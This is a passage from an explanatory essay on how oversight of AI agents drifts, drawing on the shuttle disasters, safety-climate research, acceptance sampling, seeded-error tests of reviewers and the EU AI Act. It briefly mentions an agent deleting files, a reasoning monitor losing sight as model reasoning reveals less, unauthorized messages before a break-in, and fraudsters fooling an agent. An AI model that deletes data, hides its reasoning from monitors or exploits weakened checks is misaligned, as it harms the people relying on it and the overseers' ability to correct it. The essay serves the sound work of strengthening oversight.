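According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said nobody could do anything about the damage even if they saw it. The Board disagreed and described a repair and a rescue that might have brought the crew home.

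### Why the reforms had not lasted

NASA made many of the changes that investigators recommended after Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers' later actions had undone them. Under pressure to save money, the agency gave contractors more work and cut the staff who oversaw them, just as it was coming to depend more on the contractors' judgment.

After Challenger, NASA introduced the "in-family" label so that unfamiliar faults would get more attention. This reform helped to hide the foam problem, because familiar faults then got less attention and foam had been coming off since the first flights.

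The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one booster engineers wrote before the Challenger accident. A lack of complaints can mean either that a risk is small or that people have stopped noticing it.

### Patterns behind the accident

David Woods, in *How to Design a Safety organization*, describes how an organization can miss a trend like this one. Woods studies how people manage complex systems, and his warning patterns match the Columbia records closely:

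- Safety margins erode as people respond to production pressure. NASA was trying to meet a launch date for part of the International Space Station.
- Information becomes fragmented across departments. Two offices classified the same foam loss differently in 1992, and the disagreement resurfaced ten years later.
- Teams with different expertise check one another's work less. Ham's questions about images went to other managers.
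- Decision makers don't revise their assessment as evidence accumulates. The largest strikes became further examples of a familiar problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adds a reliance on past success as a substitute for testing, which the slide about 112 flights illustrates.

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, reviewed 33 papers about hazardous industries and identified seven common factors: production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, a growing tolerance of risk, and a weak response to early warnings.

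This list is useful for deciding where to look, but it is poor evidence that the factors come before drift. Twenty-one of the papers relied on secondary data, one person did the coding, and Sedlar and colleagues call their model "preliminary and untested". The factors may also partly reflect what people in each field like to write about. For example, a growing tolerance of risk appears in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but only three of the fourteen on health care.

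Barkett and colleagues read too much into the review. They cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined, and infer that the dynamics are structural in organizations under competitive pressure. But the reviewers searched for papers about normalized deviance or risk, so they were bound to find it in every sector they covered. None of this evidence compares organizations that drifted with similar ones that did not.

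### Eight signals for an AI deployment

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before accidents happen. The shuttle records and the research on human checkers suggest eight candidates for an organization that runs an AI system. Each has an innocent explanation that a manager should rule out before drawing conclusions.

| Group | Signal | How to measure it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
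| Decisions | Objectors must prove danger. | Two outsiders read a sample of decisions and record who had to supply evidence. | The step was small and easy to reverse. |
| Decisions | Managers keep renewing waivers. | Count open exceptions to safety rules and the extensions of each. | The rule is out of date. |
| Anomalies | Staff close repeat alerts without action. | Among alerts with a familiar cause, find the share closed without a repair. | The alert is too sensitive. |
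| Anomalies | "Known issue" labels accumulate. | Count the labels, their age and how many state a limit on acceptable severity. | Staff understand the fault, and it is harmless. |
| People | Each reviewer handles more cases. | Divide cases by hours of reviewing. | Better tools do part of the work. |
| People | Safety staff cannot stop work. | Count the stops they ordered and the times a manager overruled them, or run a drill. | Other managers reliably stop unsafe work. |
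| Checks | Reviews get shorter. | Track the median time and the share of approvals too quick for anyone to have read the case. | Cases have become simpler. |
| Checks | Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors. | Put known errors among real cases and count the catches. | This month's errors were harder, or the result was chance. |

**Decisions.** One warning sign is that people who raise a safety concern have to prove it. Engineers had to prove danger before Challenger's launch and a "mandatory need" for imagery during Columbia's flight. The decision at OpenAI to let an evaluation continue after the June 27 alert may be a milder example. Another sign is repeated waivers or extensions. Mulloy granted six waivers in a row before Challenger, and the deadline for resolving the foam problem slipped before Columbia. A deadline that moves past the event it was meant to inform is an especially useful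 sign because an outsider can spot it without understanding the technical problem.

NASA closed the 1983 anomaly after repairing the damage to the shuttle, without addressing the cause. An AI team does something similar if it restores the files an agent deleted and closes the alert without finding out why the agent deleted them. Alerts can also become so constant that people stop treating them as warnings. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study of train drivers who routinely travel under caution signals for the whole of some journeys.

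A drop in reported anomalies is hard to interpret. According to the review, a 2013 study by Dillon, Tinsley and two other researchers found that reported shuttle anomalies declined before both accidents. They think people had stopped reporting familiar problems, though repairs could produce the same decline. An organization can distinguish the two by having someone grade a sample of the raw logs by the original criteria. When the Board had NASA re-examine its old images, NASA found two ramp losses, from 1992 and 1994, that nobody had noticed.

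Complaints from outsiders provide another comparison. *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance* (Wiig et al.) cites inquiries into English maternity services that found similar failures repeated despite warnings from families and staff. The refund shop could count customer complaints that match no internal alert. A rise in that count would suggest that its staff were missing problems, or that the shop had made complaining easier.

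NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about the possible request for images and deferred to the shuttle managers, so a job title is weak evidence of the power to stop work. A drill is more informative than a year in which safety staff ordered no stops, since perhaps nothing needed stopping. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety objections receive written answers, which would also let organizations count the ones that managers ignored. Evidence about workload comes mainly from the experiments in which people with several tasks neglected the automated one.

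The evidence for using review time to judge whether clerks check their cases is mostly common sense. Most people need nearly a minute to read 200 words, so a clerk who approves a 200-word case in three seconds has not read it. But a clerk can also look at the screen for a minute without reading. Seeding cases with known errors avoids this problem because it measures whether clerks catch mistakes.

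Several signals can have a single cause. If the refund shop's business doubled and it hired nobody, each clerk would handle more cases, reviews would get shorter, and more of the faults behind repeat alerts would go unfixed. A manager should treat these three changes as a single warning about staffing rather than as independent warnings of drift.

### Why approval rates reveal so little

Many organizations already record how often reviewers approve an AI system's actions, and it is tempting to read a very high rate as carelessness. Suppose that 0.5 percent of an agent's actions are bad, so that 10,000 actions include 50 bad ones. Three reviewers might handle them as follows:

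| Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 50 good actions by mistake | 0 | 50 | 99.5% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the careless one differ by only half a percentage point. The third reviewer misses every bad action but has the same approval rate as the perfect one.

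The approval rate is even less informative in practice because nobody knows beforehand what share of actions are bad. If a reviewer never rejects a good action, the approval rate is 1 − b × c, where b is the share of actions that are bad and c is the share of bad actions the reviewer catches. An approval rate of 99.8 percent could mean that 0.2 percent of actions are bad and the reviewer catches them all, or that 0.5 percent are bad and the reviewer catches 40 percent of them. The high approval rate among Claude Code users is ambiguous for the same reason.

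A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. A rise from 99.5 to 99.8 percent over a year could mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped paying attention, and based on theories of drift, we would expect both at once.

### What 20 seeded errors a month would reveal

An organization that seeds errors into the work under review knows how many it added, so it can directly estimate c, the share of errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who approves everything would catch none of 20 seeded errors, and a manager would know within a month that the reviewer was missing them.

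Gradual decline is harder to detect. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 errors one month, their estimated catch rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 97 percent. If they catch 14 of 20 the next month, the interval is about 48 to 85 percent. The intervals overlap, so the drop could be due to chance.

Suppose the refund shop's clerks normally catch 90 percent, and the manager investigates whenever they miss five or more of the month's 20 errors. The chance of an investigation depends on the true catch rate:

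| True catch rate | Chance of an investigation that month |
|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 99% |

A fall from 90 to 80 percent doubles the number of errors that get through, and this rule would miss it in nearly two months out of three. The shop would need about 70 seeded errors instead of 20 to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the fall in a given month, with a similar rate of false alarms. Because the 4 percent chance of a false alarm recurs every month, a shop whose clerks never got worse would still have about a 41 percent chance of at least one needless investigation a year.

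Combining months narrows the uncertainty. If clerks catch 54 of 60 errors in a quarter, the interval for their true catch rate is about 80 to 95 percent, and 216 of 240 in a year narrows it to 86 to 93 percent. But a yearly average can hide a decline that began in September, so it makes sense to look at both monthly and quarterly results. Twenty errors a month are too few to rank individual clerks. With five clerks, each would see only four errors, and one who truly catches 90 percent would miss at least one about a third of the time.

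These calculations assume that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the shop will overestimate the share of real errors it catches, even if the estimate is precise.

### Do such signals predict accidents?

The largest relevant body of evidence is on safety climate, or employees' perceptions of their organization's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and compare the answers with injuries.

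In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) pooled 53 results from this research and found that 42 compared questionnaire answers with injuries that had already happened. Those 42 can't show that a poor climate predicts injuries, because people who have just seen a colleague hurt may rate their employer's safety lower.

The other 11 results relate the climate of whole groups or organizations to their later injuries. A better climate went with fewer injuries, with an average correlation of −0.24, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, a workplace with a worse climate than average has about a 58 percent chance of more injuries than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The correlation varied widely between settings, plausibly from −0.65 to +0.18. Earlier injuries predicted later climate slightly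 better, at −0.29. An older meta-analysis by Clarke found that climate was the better predictor, with a correlation of −0.33 with later injuries, but it mixed individual opinions with group averages.

Employees' belief that management was committed to safety was the questionnaire's most dependable predictor of later injuries. Stronger belief went with fewer injuries, with a correlation of −0.30 (plausible range −0.41 to −0.18). Favorable ratings of safety procedures and safety communication went with slightly more injuries, although each finding rests on only four results. Asking an AI system's reviewers whether their managers would accept a delay for safety may therefore be more useful than asking whether the company has a good procedure.

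*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), another meta-analysis, found that safety knowledge and motivation were most strongly related to safe behavior, closely followed by safety climate. A survey of attitudes would not identify a reviewer who wants to work safely but doesn't know what a dangerous command looks like.

This evidence is weaker support for predicting disasters. Only two of the 11 forward-looking results counted just the injuries serious enough for official reporting, and their average correlation was close to zero. Predictions also became weaker as the period after the survey grew longer. Unreported injuries add noise, since an audit that Beus and colleagues cite suggested that employees might not report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses.

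Frequent small harms can also be a poor guide to rare large ones. Herrera and Hovden (2008) repeat the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's criticism that the oil company BP judged the safety of its industrial processes by past personal injuries. A plant can reduce slips and falls while its risk of an explosion grows. A company would make the same mistake if it judged an agent's risk of deleting a database by counting errors in the agent's emails.

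Even a much better indicator would mostly raise false alarms, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 organizations will have one this year, and a checklist flags 8 of those 10 along with 20 percent of the rest. Only 4 percent of the 206 flagged organizations will have an accident, though that is still about 15 times the rate among those it doesn't flag. Such a checklist would be good enough for deciding where to send an inspector, but not for predicting that a particular company will have an accident.

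### The hindsight objection

Critics of the theory argue that investigators find drift only after a disaster, in organizations chosen because they had failed. For example, *When Principles Erode* (2026), a post from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes drift in the Challenger, Columbia and crewed Starliner test cases as accumulating until failure was inevitable. But the bipod ramp on the shuttle's external tank is known to have lost foam on seven flights, and six of them landed safely. Nobody could have shown from the records in 2002 that the seventh would be fatal.

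One serious problem with using accepted anomalies and renewed waivers to predict drift is that there is no comparison group. Shuttle engineers expected many anomalies on every mission, and most of the ones they accepted never hurt anyone. If safe organizations accept anomalies and renew waivers just as often as unsafe ones, these signals predict nothing.

Second, Woods observes that evidence of new dangers seems strong and unambiguous only after a failure, so warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. The Columbia investigators tried to guard against this, and rejected Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette because a player knows that death may be imminent.

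Third, the theory can seem to explain any outcome. If an organization shows all the signs, an accident can be blamed on drift and the lack of one on luck. The Board warned that another accident was likely if NASA did not correct its lasting flaws. NASA then flew 22 more shuttle missions, the last in 2011, without losing a shuttle. This record barely tests the warning. NASA may have corrected the flaws, and even if nothing had changed, 22 safe flights in a row would have had a 68 percent chance at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights.

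Dated documents are the best evidence of how well these signals predict drift. On October 31, 2002, eleven weeks before Columbia's launch, a reader with access to NASA's files could have seen that managers had for the first time refused to call a ramp loss an anomaly, that the investigation was due after the next launch, and that the 99 percent estimate omitted known losses. This evidence is incomplete, though, because the reader might also have found equally bad decisions about parts that never failed.

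The near-miss and rare-target experiments help with the missing comparison group because researchers could compare participants across conditions and didn't select them for having caused a disaster. The forward-looking studies of safety climate also include workplaces that stayed safe. Together, these studies make it likely that some of the mechanisms are real, but they don't show that these mechanisms gradually weaken a whole organization's checks.

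The third part requires predicting a different outcome, the weakening of checks. According to the theory, checks weaken when nothing goes wrong, and an organization can measure this directly even if it never has an accident. For example, if a deployment's reviewers catch 90 percent of seeded errors in January and 60 percent in December, the check has weakened. If catch rates hold steady through long periods without incidents, the theory is wrong about that kind of deployment.

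### A study that could refute the theory

The tests that Barkett and colleagues propose use policy revisions, former employees' accounts and government documents, which exist mostly for famous organizations. A stronger test would follow ordinary AI deployments from the day they start, before anyone knows which will have trouble. It could work like this:

1. Recruit about 135 deployments in which people review an AI agent's actions. That is enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one between safety climate and later injuries.
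2. Record each deployment's original rules for review, so that nobody can later redefine what counted as normal.
3. Have outsiders run seeded tests every month and audit a random sample of the agent's actions to estimate its true error rate.
4. Have other researchers, who do not see those results, score the eight signals every quarter.
5. Publish the predictions before collecting any data.

The main prediction would be that deployments with worse signals in one quarter have lower catch rates six months later, after allowing for their current catch rates and workloads. If the true correlation were zero, the estimated range from a study of this size would typically be −0.17 to 0.17. That would rule out a correlation as strong as the one for safety climate, so the list of signals would have failed as a predictor.

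A second prediction tests the claim that success itself weakens checks. Among equally unreliable agents, some will make a visible error early on and others, by luck, will not. If the claim is right, managers of the lucky agents should cut reviews sooner. If managers instead cut reviews according to the audited error rate, they are learning from good evidence and the cuts are not drift.

Researchers could make this comparison cleaner by randomly dividing the managers into two groups. One would receive a monthly count of days without harm, and the other the same record expressed as an upper bound on the failure rate, calculated with the rule of three. Larger cuts in the first group would show that managers infer more safety from a clean record than it supports. No difference would count against that part of the theory.

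The researchers should also survey the staff more than once, because attitudes may follow missed errors as well as precede them. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) considered both possibilities in examining safety climate and industrial process incidents over one year.

Companies that volunteer for the study are probably more careful than average, and reviewers who know about the seeded errors may stay more alert than usual. Both would make drift harder to find, so a negative result would apply most clearly to companies that test their checks. A sample of 135 deployments would also include too few disasters to measure how often a weakened check leads to one. If the tests showed that a company's reviewers were missing most dangerous actions, the researchers would have to warn the company. They would need to decide beforehand what catch rate triggers a warning, and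 count any deployment that triggers one as having a failed check.

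## How can an organization relax a check without drifting?

An organization that uses an AI system for long enough will find good reasons to check it less. Managers who cut reviews because an audit found few errors are learning from evidence, and never making such cuts would waste a lot of staff time. But it is hard to tell these cuts from drift before a loss occurs.

### The case for relaxing checks

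Suppose a clerk takes one minute to read each refund. Reading all 1,000 takes nearly 17 hours a day, which costs about $330 at $20 an hour. The agent gets two refunds a day wrong, and clerks catch 90 percent of those. If a typical mistake costs $50, the reviews save $90 a day. If ordinary mistakes were the only risk, the refund shop should have cut its reviews in the first month.

A check can also keep taking up people's time after it has stopped catching problems, as it did for the many testers who approved a dangerous command without a second look. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems that include a person only to satisfy a requirement and were never designed to take that person's judgment into account. Removing such a step loses little safety and may add some, because other teams stop relying on a protection that doesn't exist.

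Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher and a founder of the field of resilience engineering, argues more generally in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that work usually goes well because people adjust it to conditions that the procedure writers did not foresee. The same adjustments sometimes combine to cause an accident. So when investigators find that someone skipped a step before an accident, people probably also skipped it on hundreds of days without an accident, and banning the practice may remove the flexibility that normally keeps people safe. For example, a clerk who abandons a ten-item form to phone a customer whose account looks hijacked is protecting the shop by breaking procedure.

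Refusing every relaxation has its own danger, since people tend to drop rules that don't fit their work, as Snook's theory predicts.

Hollnagel's argument is strongest where people soon see the results of their adjustments. The clerk who phones the customer finds out within minutes whether the account was hijacked, but a clerk who skips reading a refund learns nothing, because 499 times in 500 the refund was correct. People can adapt their own tasks by trial and error, but they need other evidence to safely adapt a check on a reliable system, because nearly every trial looks like a success.

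### What separates a decision from drift

A relaxation is a decision when it meets five conditions:

1. Someone has gathered evidence about the check being relaxed, and not just about the system's results while the check was in place.
2. A named person owns the change and will have to answer for it.
3. A written record gives the reason, the evidence, the original standard and the teams that rely on the check.
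4. The relaxation has an expiry date, after which the old check returns unless somebody makes a fresh case.
5. A trigger, chosen in advance, restores the check earlier if conditions change.

The refund shop could have gathered the evidence with a trial run. For a month, clerks would keep reading every refund while software randomly marked the half they would skip under the new rule. Their corrections to the marked refunds would show what kinds of errors would go uncorrected under that rule, and how many. If they corrected 27 marked refunds, none of them above $100, the shop could expect about 27 extra small losses a month and might sensibly accept them.

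The trial would reveal little about large losses. Even if clerks found no error above $1,000 in five months, or about 150,000 refunds, by the rule of three there could still be as many as about eight a year, assuming that clerks catch 90 percent of such errors. The shop could limit that risk with less work by capping the agent's total daily payments, since a cap requires no reading and works on holiday weekends. Often the best way to relax a time-consuming check is to identify the failure it was guarding against and find a safeguard against that failure that takes less work.

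A trigger has to work after the check has shrunk. The shop could use "Restore full review if clerks find two errors in any 200 refunds they read," which works however many refunds they read in a day. "Restore full review if known errors rise" would fail, because clerks who read fewer refunds find fewer errors. The shop also needs enough people available to carry out the full review. If it has let most of its clerks go, it can realistically only slow the agent down or pause it.

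Signing and filing a waiver does not guarantee any of this. Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers before Challenger each had an owner and a record, and each in effect expired because it covered a single flight. They lacked independent evidence that the joint was safe and a trigger that someone else controlled. A relaxation that meets all five conditions can still be a mistake, but the organization then has a fair chance of catching it while it is small.

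### How factories decide to inspect less

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI. A buyer who receives thousands of parts can't examine them all, so inspectors take a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch on the result. Statisticians call this acceptance sampling. The best-known rules come from the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), or MIL-STD-105E. It has three levels of inspection (normal, tightened and reduced), and it specifies when inspectors must switch:

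| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row have passed normal inspection, the total number of defects in their samples is below a set limit, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable. |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails or gives a borderline result, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it. |
| Normal to tightened | Two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. |
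| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass. |
| Tightened to a halt | Five batches fail in total. Acceptance stops until someone corrects the cause, and then resumes at the tightened level. |

Inspectors relax a check only after ten good batches, but they restore it after one bad one. A drifting organization usually does the reverse, relaxing after a quiet spell and returning to the old standard only after a disaster. Besides a good record, relaxing a check requires steady production and somebody who wants the change. ISO (1999), the international standards body, describes reduced inspection as an incentive offered "at the discretion of the responsible authority", and tightened inspection as protection for the consumer.

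For example, the shop might treat a day's 1,000 refunds as a batch and tolerate errors in 1 percent of them. At the normal level, clerks read 80 refunds, and the batch fails if three or more are wrong. At the tightened level, they still read 80, but the batch fails if two or more are wrong. At the reduced level, they read only 32. The batch fails if three or more are wrong, and if two are wrong, it passes but reduced inspection ends.

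| True error rate | Chance that a batch passes normal inspection | Chance that ten in a row pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 62% |
| 2% | 78% | 9% |
| 5% | 23% | Less than one in a million |

A seriously bad agent would almost never qualify for reduced inspection. An agent with twice the tolerated error rate occasionally would, although the limit on total defects makes this less likely than the table suggests. If an agent's error rate rose to 5 percent after inspection had been reduced, the shop would have a 48 percent chance each day of returning to normal inspection, and a 99 percent chance of doing so within a week.

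The military later withdrew MIL-STD-105, but according to Quality Magazine (2026) its rules remain in an American standard and an international one, ISO 2859-1. The international version replaces the ten-batch rule with a running score. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspectors may reduce inspection once the score reaches 30, and a single rejected batch still ends reduced inspection. The latest edition, from ISO (2026), adds skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors accept some batches without inspecting them. A newer military standard, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, is usefully stricter, because five good batches end tightened inspection only if someone has also corrected the cause of the defects. NASA would not have met that requirement when it closed the 1983 foam anomaly, because it had repaired the tiles but not the tank.

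### Reading an agent's work by these rules

An AI agent produces a stream of work rather than batches, so a related method suits it better. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a plan for continuous production in 1943. Under his plan, inspectors examine every item until a set number in a row have no defects. They then examine a random fraction until they find a defect, when they return to examining every item.

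Suppose clerks at the refund shop read every refund until 500 in a row are correct, and then one in ten until they find an error. If errors are independent and clerks recognize every one they read, the long-run share of refunds they read is f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^500), where f is the sampling fraction, here 0.1, and p is the agent's error rate:

| The agent errs once in | Share of refunds clerks read | Errors that get through in every 1,000 refunds |
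|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 94% | 0.6 |

The share of refunds checked depends on the agent's performance, not on a schedule. On average, at most about 2.2 errors per 1,000 refunds get through, whatever the agent's error rate, as long as that rate is constant. The shop's fixed rate of checking one refund in fifty sets no such limit. If the agent erred on one refund in 100, the fixed rate would let through nearly all ten errors in every 1,000.

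The plan fails if the clerks don't pay attention. If they catch only half of the errors they read, an agent that errs once in 100 refunds appears to err once in 200. The clerks then read 58 percent of refunds instead of 94 percent, and the errors that get through rise from 0.6 to about 7 in every 1,000 refunds. Factory inspectors miss defects too, but the clerks' misses are harder to spot because a mistaken refund doesn't look wrong on the screen.

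The comparison with a factory is also imperfect because MIL-STD-105E assumes a "stable environment" and batches made under essentially the same conditions. A new version of the underlying model is more like a new factory than another batch from the same one, so clerks should go back to reading everything after each update. That requires the vendor to announce its updates, or the shop to lock the version it uses.

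An agent's errors are also not independent. If fraudsters discover wording that fools it, the error rate may jump from 0.2 percent to 10 percent in an evening. Sampling detects such a jump fairly well once it has begun. Clerks who read 32 refunds from such a day would have an 84 percent chance of finding at least two bad ones. But nothing in the previous ten good days would have predicted the jump, so a good record is a weaker reason to reduce inspection for an AI agent than for a lathe.

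The timing of a check also matters, because a buyer can return a bad batch of bolts, but a refund may already be in a thief's bank account by the time a clerk reviews it. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents a failure before or while it happens, from oversight, which mostly detects failures afterward or sets policy. Reading a sample of refunds before the day's payments go out is control. By the next morning it is oversight, and it limits the damage only if someone can then stop the agent.

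Sampling is the wrong way to catch rare catastrophes. MIL-STD-105E excludes products whose acceptable defect rate is below one in 10,000. An organization that fears an agent will delete its customer database once in a million commands should keep reviewing every command that could delete it, or remove the agent's permission to run such commands.

### Testing the people who check

Every sampling rule depends on how many errors reviewers catch, so somebody has to measure that number. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the bag see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who pass it see a message that they missed the inserted image. A supervisor can later compare the results.

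A seeded test of an AI agent's reviewers could work much the same way. Staff would take errors the agent has made, change the names and amounts, and place them among the day's cases. Reviewers would know that such cases exist but not which ones are planted. The software must block a planted action even when a reviewer approves it, so that the test doesn't cause the harm reviewers are supposed to prevent. Anthropic's study of permission prompts had this safeguard.

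Seeding also makes errors more common. Clerks who read 2,000 refunds a month from an agent that errs once in 500 would see about four real errors. Adding 20 planted ones would give them six times as many, which should help them catch errors, as planted targets did in the laboratory. The measured catch rate therefore applies only while the seeding continues. A manager who stopped the tests because clerks were catching 90 percent would repeat the original mistake with a different check.

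Seeding fails mainly when the seeds are unrealistic. Screeners who see the same artificial gun for the tenth time may recognize the picture, and clerks may learn that planted refunds always have odd names. Seeds also cover only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Airports mostly keep their results secret, so there is little public evidence about how well screeners' scores predict their performance against real smugglers.

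Regular practice without the AI can help maintain the skill behind the check. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, out of concern that autopilots were eroding their skills. At the shop, each clerk could decide 20 refunds a week before seeing what the agent proposed. Each disagreement would reveal a possible error by the clerk or the agent, so the practice would also help measure the agent's accuracy. It could fail if clerks practiced only on easy cases, or if managers dropped it in the first busy week. We don't know how much practice is enough. The Polish colonoscopy study found that doctors did worse without their software, but it didn't test whether occasional unaided examinations would have prevented this.

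### Stopping work and letting permissions lapse

When a trigger goes off, someone must be able to act on it. An independent safety officer with the authority to stop an AI system is useful because the managers who run the system bear the cost of every pause. If pausing the refund agent for an afternoon costs $1,000 and a real fault would cost $50,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2 percent, and a manager who asks for proof before stopping applies a far higher standard than that.

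The same arithmetic explains why this authority tends to weaken. At a 2 percent threshold, up to 49 of every 50 stops will prove unnecessary. If managers judge the officer by that record, they will punish good decisions. NASA's safety staff had little independence before either shuttle accident. Separate funding, a supervisor outside the program and occasional drills should help the officer keep this authority. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from accidents in which they were missing, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between organizations with and without them.

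Expiring waivers address the slower problem of permissions that stay in force after users stop wanting them. If each standing permission in Claude Code lapsed after 30 days, users would have to decide again whether to keep it. Many would click "renew" without thinking, just as they had clicked "approve".

Renewing a waiver should be harder than getting it the first time. An organization could require new evidence and a different approver for each renewal, and allow perhaps two renewals before it must either restore the rule or openly change it. Changing the rule is sometimes right, because a waiver that everyone needs usually means the rule is out of date. The waiver should also expire before the next risky event, unlike the deadline for NASA's foam investigation.

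### Reports without punishment

People who do the work often know about a weak check long before their managers do. The model for getting them to report it is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

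Two features of a reporting system seem especially useful for AI deployments. Reports go to an organization that can't discipline the reporter, and they cover events that did no harm. A clerk could admit to approving a whole page of refunds without reading them, and a programmer could describe the command that nearly wiped a server. At OpenAI, a team had noticed unauthorized messages weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A report of this kind about those messages would have needed someone outside the team with a duty to respond.

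The aviation system has collected a vast number of reports over the decades, so protection evidently persuades people to report. It is harder to show that the system has prevented accidents, because flying became safer for many other reasons in the same period. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because a rise can mean more problems or more trust. As Dekker pointed out, people report what seems abnormal to them, so a practice that everyone has come to accept will produce no reports. Incident reporting therefore works best alongside seeded tests, which don't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong.

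### Replacing a reviewer with software

An organization may also remove human review because software does the job better, as Anthropic did after its classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers refused. Manheim and Homewood note that limits built in beforehand can be the only workable control when a system acts too fast for people to keep up, or when reviewers would cost too much.

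To compare the two checks fairly, the organization can run both on the same cases and count the errors that only the human caught. If there are hardly any, the human adds little. Otherwise, the organization can look for a pattern in them. For example, clerks might miss most bad refunds but reliably notice when a regular customer writes in an unfamiliar style, and the shop could send them just those cases.

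The replacement also needs checking, and spot checks are a weak way to do it. If two in every 10,000 commands that a classifier approves are dangerous, a person who reads a random 100 approved commands has a 98 percent chance of finding none. Seeding dangerous commands to see whether the classifier catches them is much more efficient. The seeded commands should include new kinds of attack, because a classifier built on a similar model to the agent may share the agent's blind spots.

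An automated check can weaken even if nobody changes it. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning becomes less useful if the next model's reasoning reveals less, as OpenAI found with Astra. Each update to the agent is therefore a reason to test the monitor again.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties of this kind. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use one in their work. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but a shop's refund agent probably would not, nor would most coding agents.

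These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

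Once the duties apply, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest aim because neither training nor instructions prevented the bias in experiments. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

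Deployers will have duties of their own, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*:

- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.
- If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.
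- They must immediately report a serious incident, first to the provider.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months.

The suspension duty comes closest to a trigger for restoring a check, and its "reason to consider" standard puts the burden of proof in the right place. The logging minimum is too short to reveal slow drift. The refund shop's reviews shrank over 18 months, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would by then have no logs showing how its original check performed.

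Providers will have to report serious incidents to the national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two for a widespread infringement or certain other serious incidents. Providers must then investigate, and they may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until they have told the authorities. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks as one purpose of the duty. But the legal definition of a serious incident covers only events that lead to harm, so it excludes near misses, which could give the earliest warning.

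Sources disagree about when the duty to report incidents begins. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the law, gives August 2, 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2027 and 2028. The later dates seem more plausible because one of the three sections of the Act that the July regulation explicitly postponed contains the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems the reporting duty could cover. The evidence for the earlier date is that incident reporting is in a different chapter from the postponed sections.

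A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. How long the exemption lasts for other systems will depend largely on what counts as significant, since a provider could make many small updates that each seem too minor to qualify.

A broader duty already applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, including the refund shop if it operates in the EU. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The July regulation softened this duty too, and the law now states that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. National authorities gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, enforcement can start in practice only where a country has set up its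 authority. For now, little in the AI Act prevents a European company from ending its review of its agent's work, though another law or a contract may require it.
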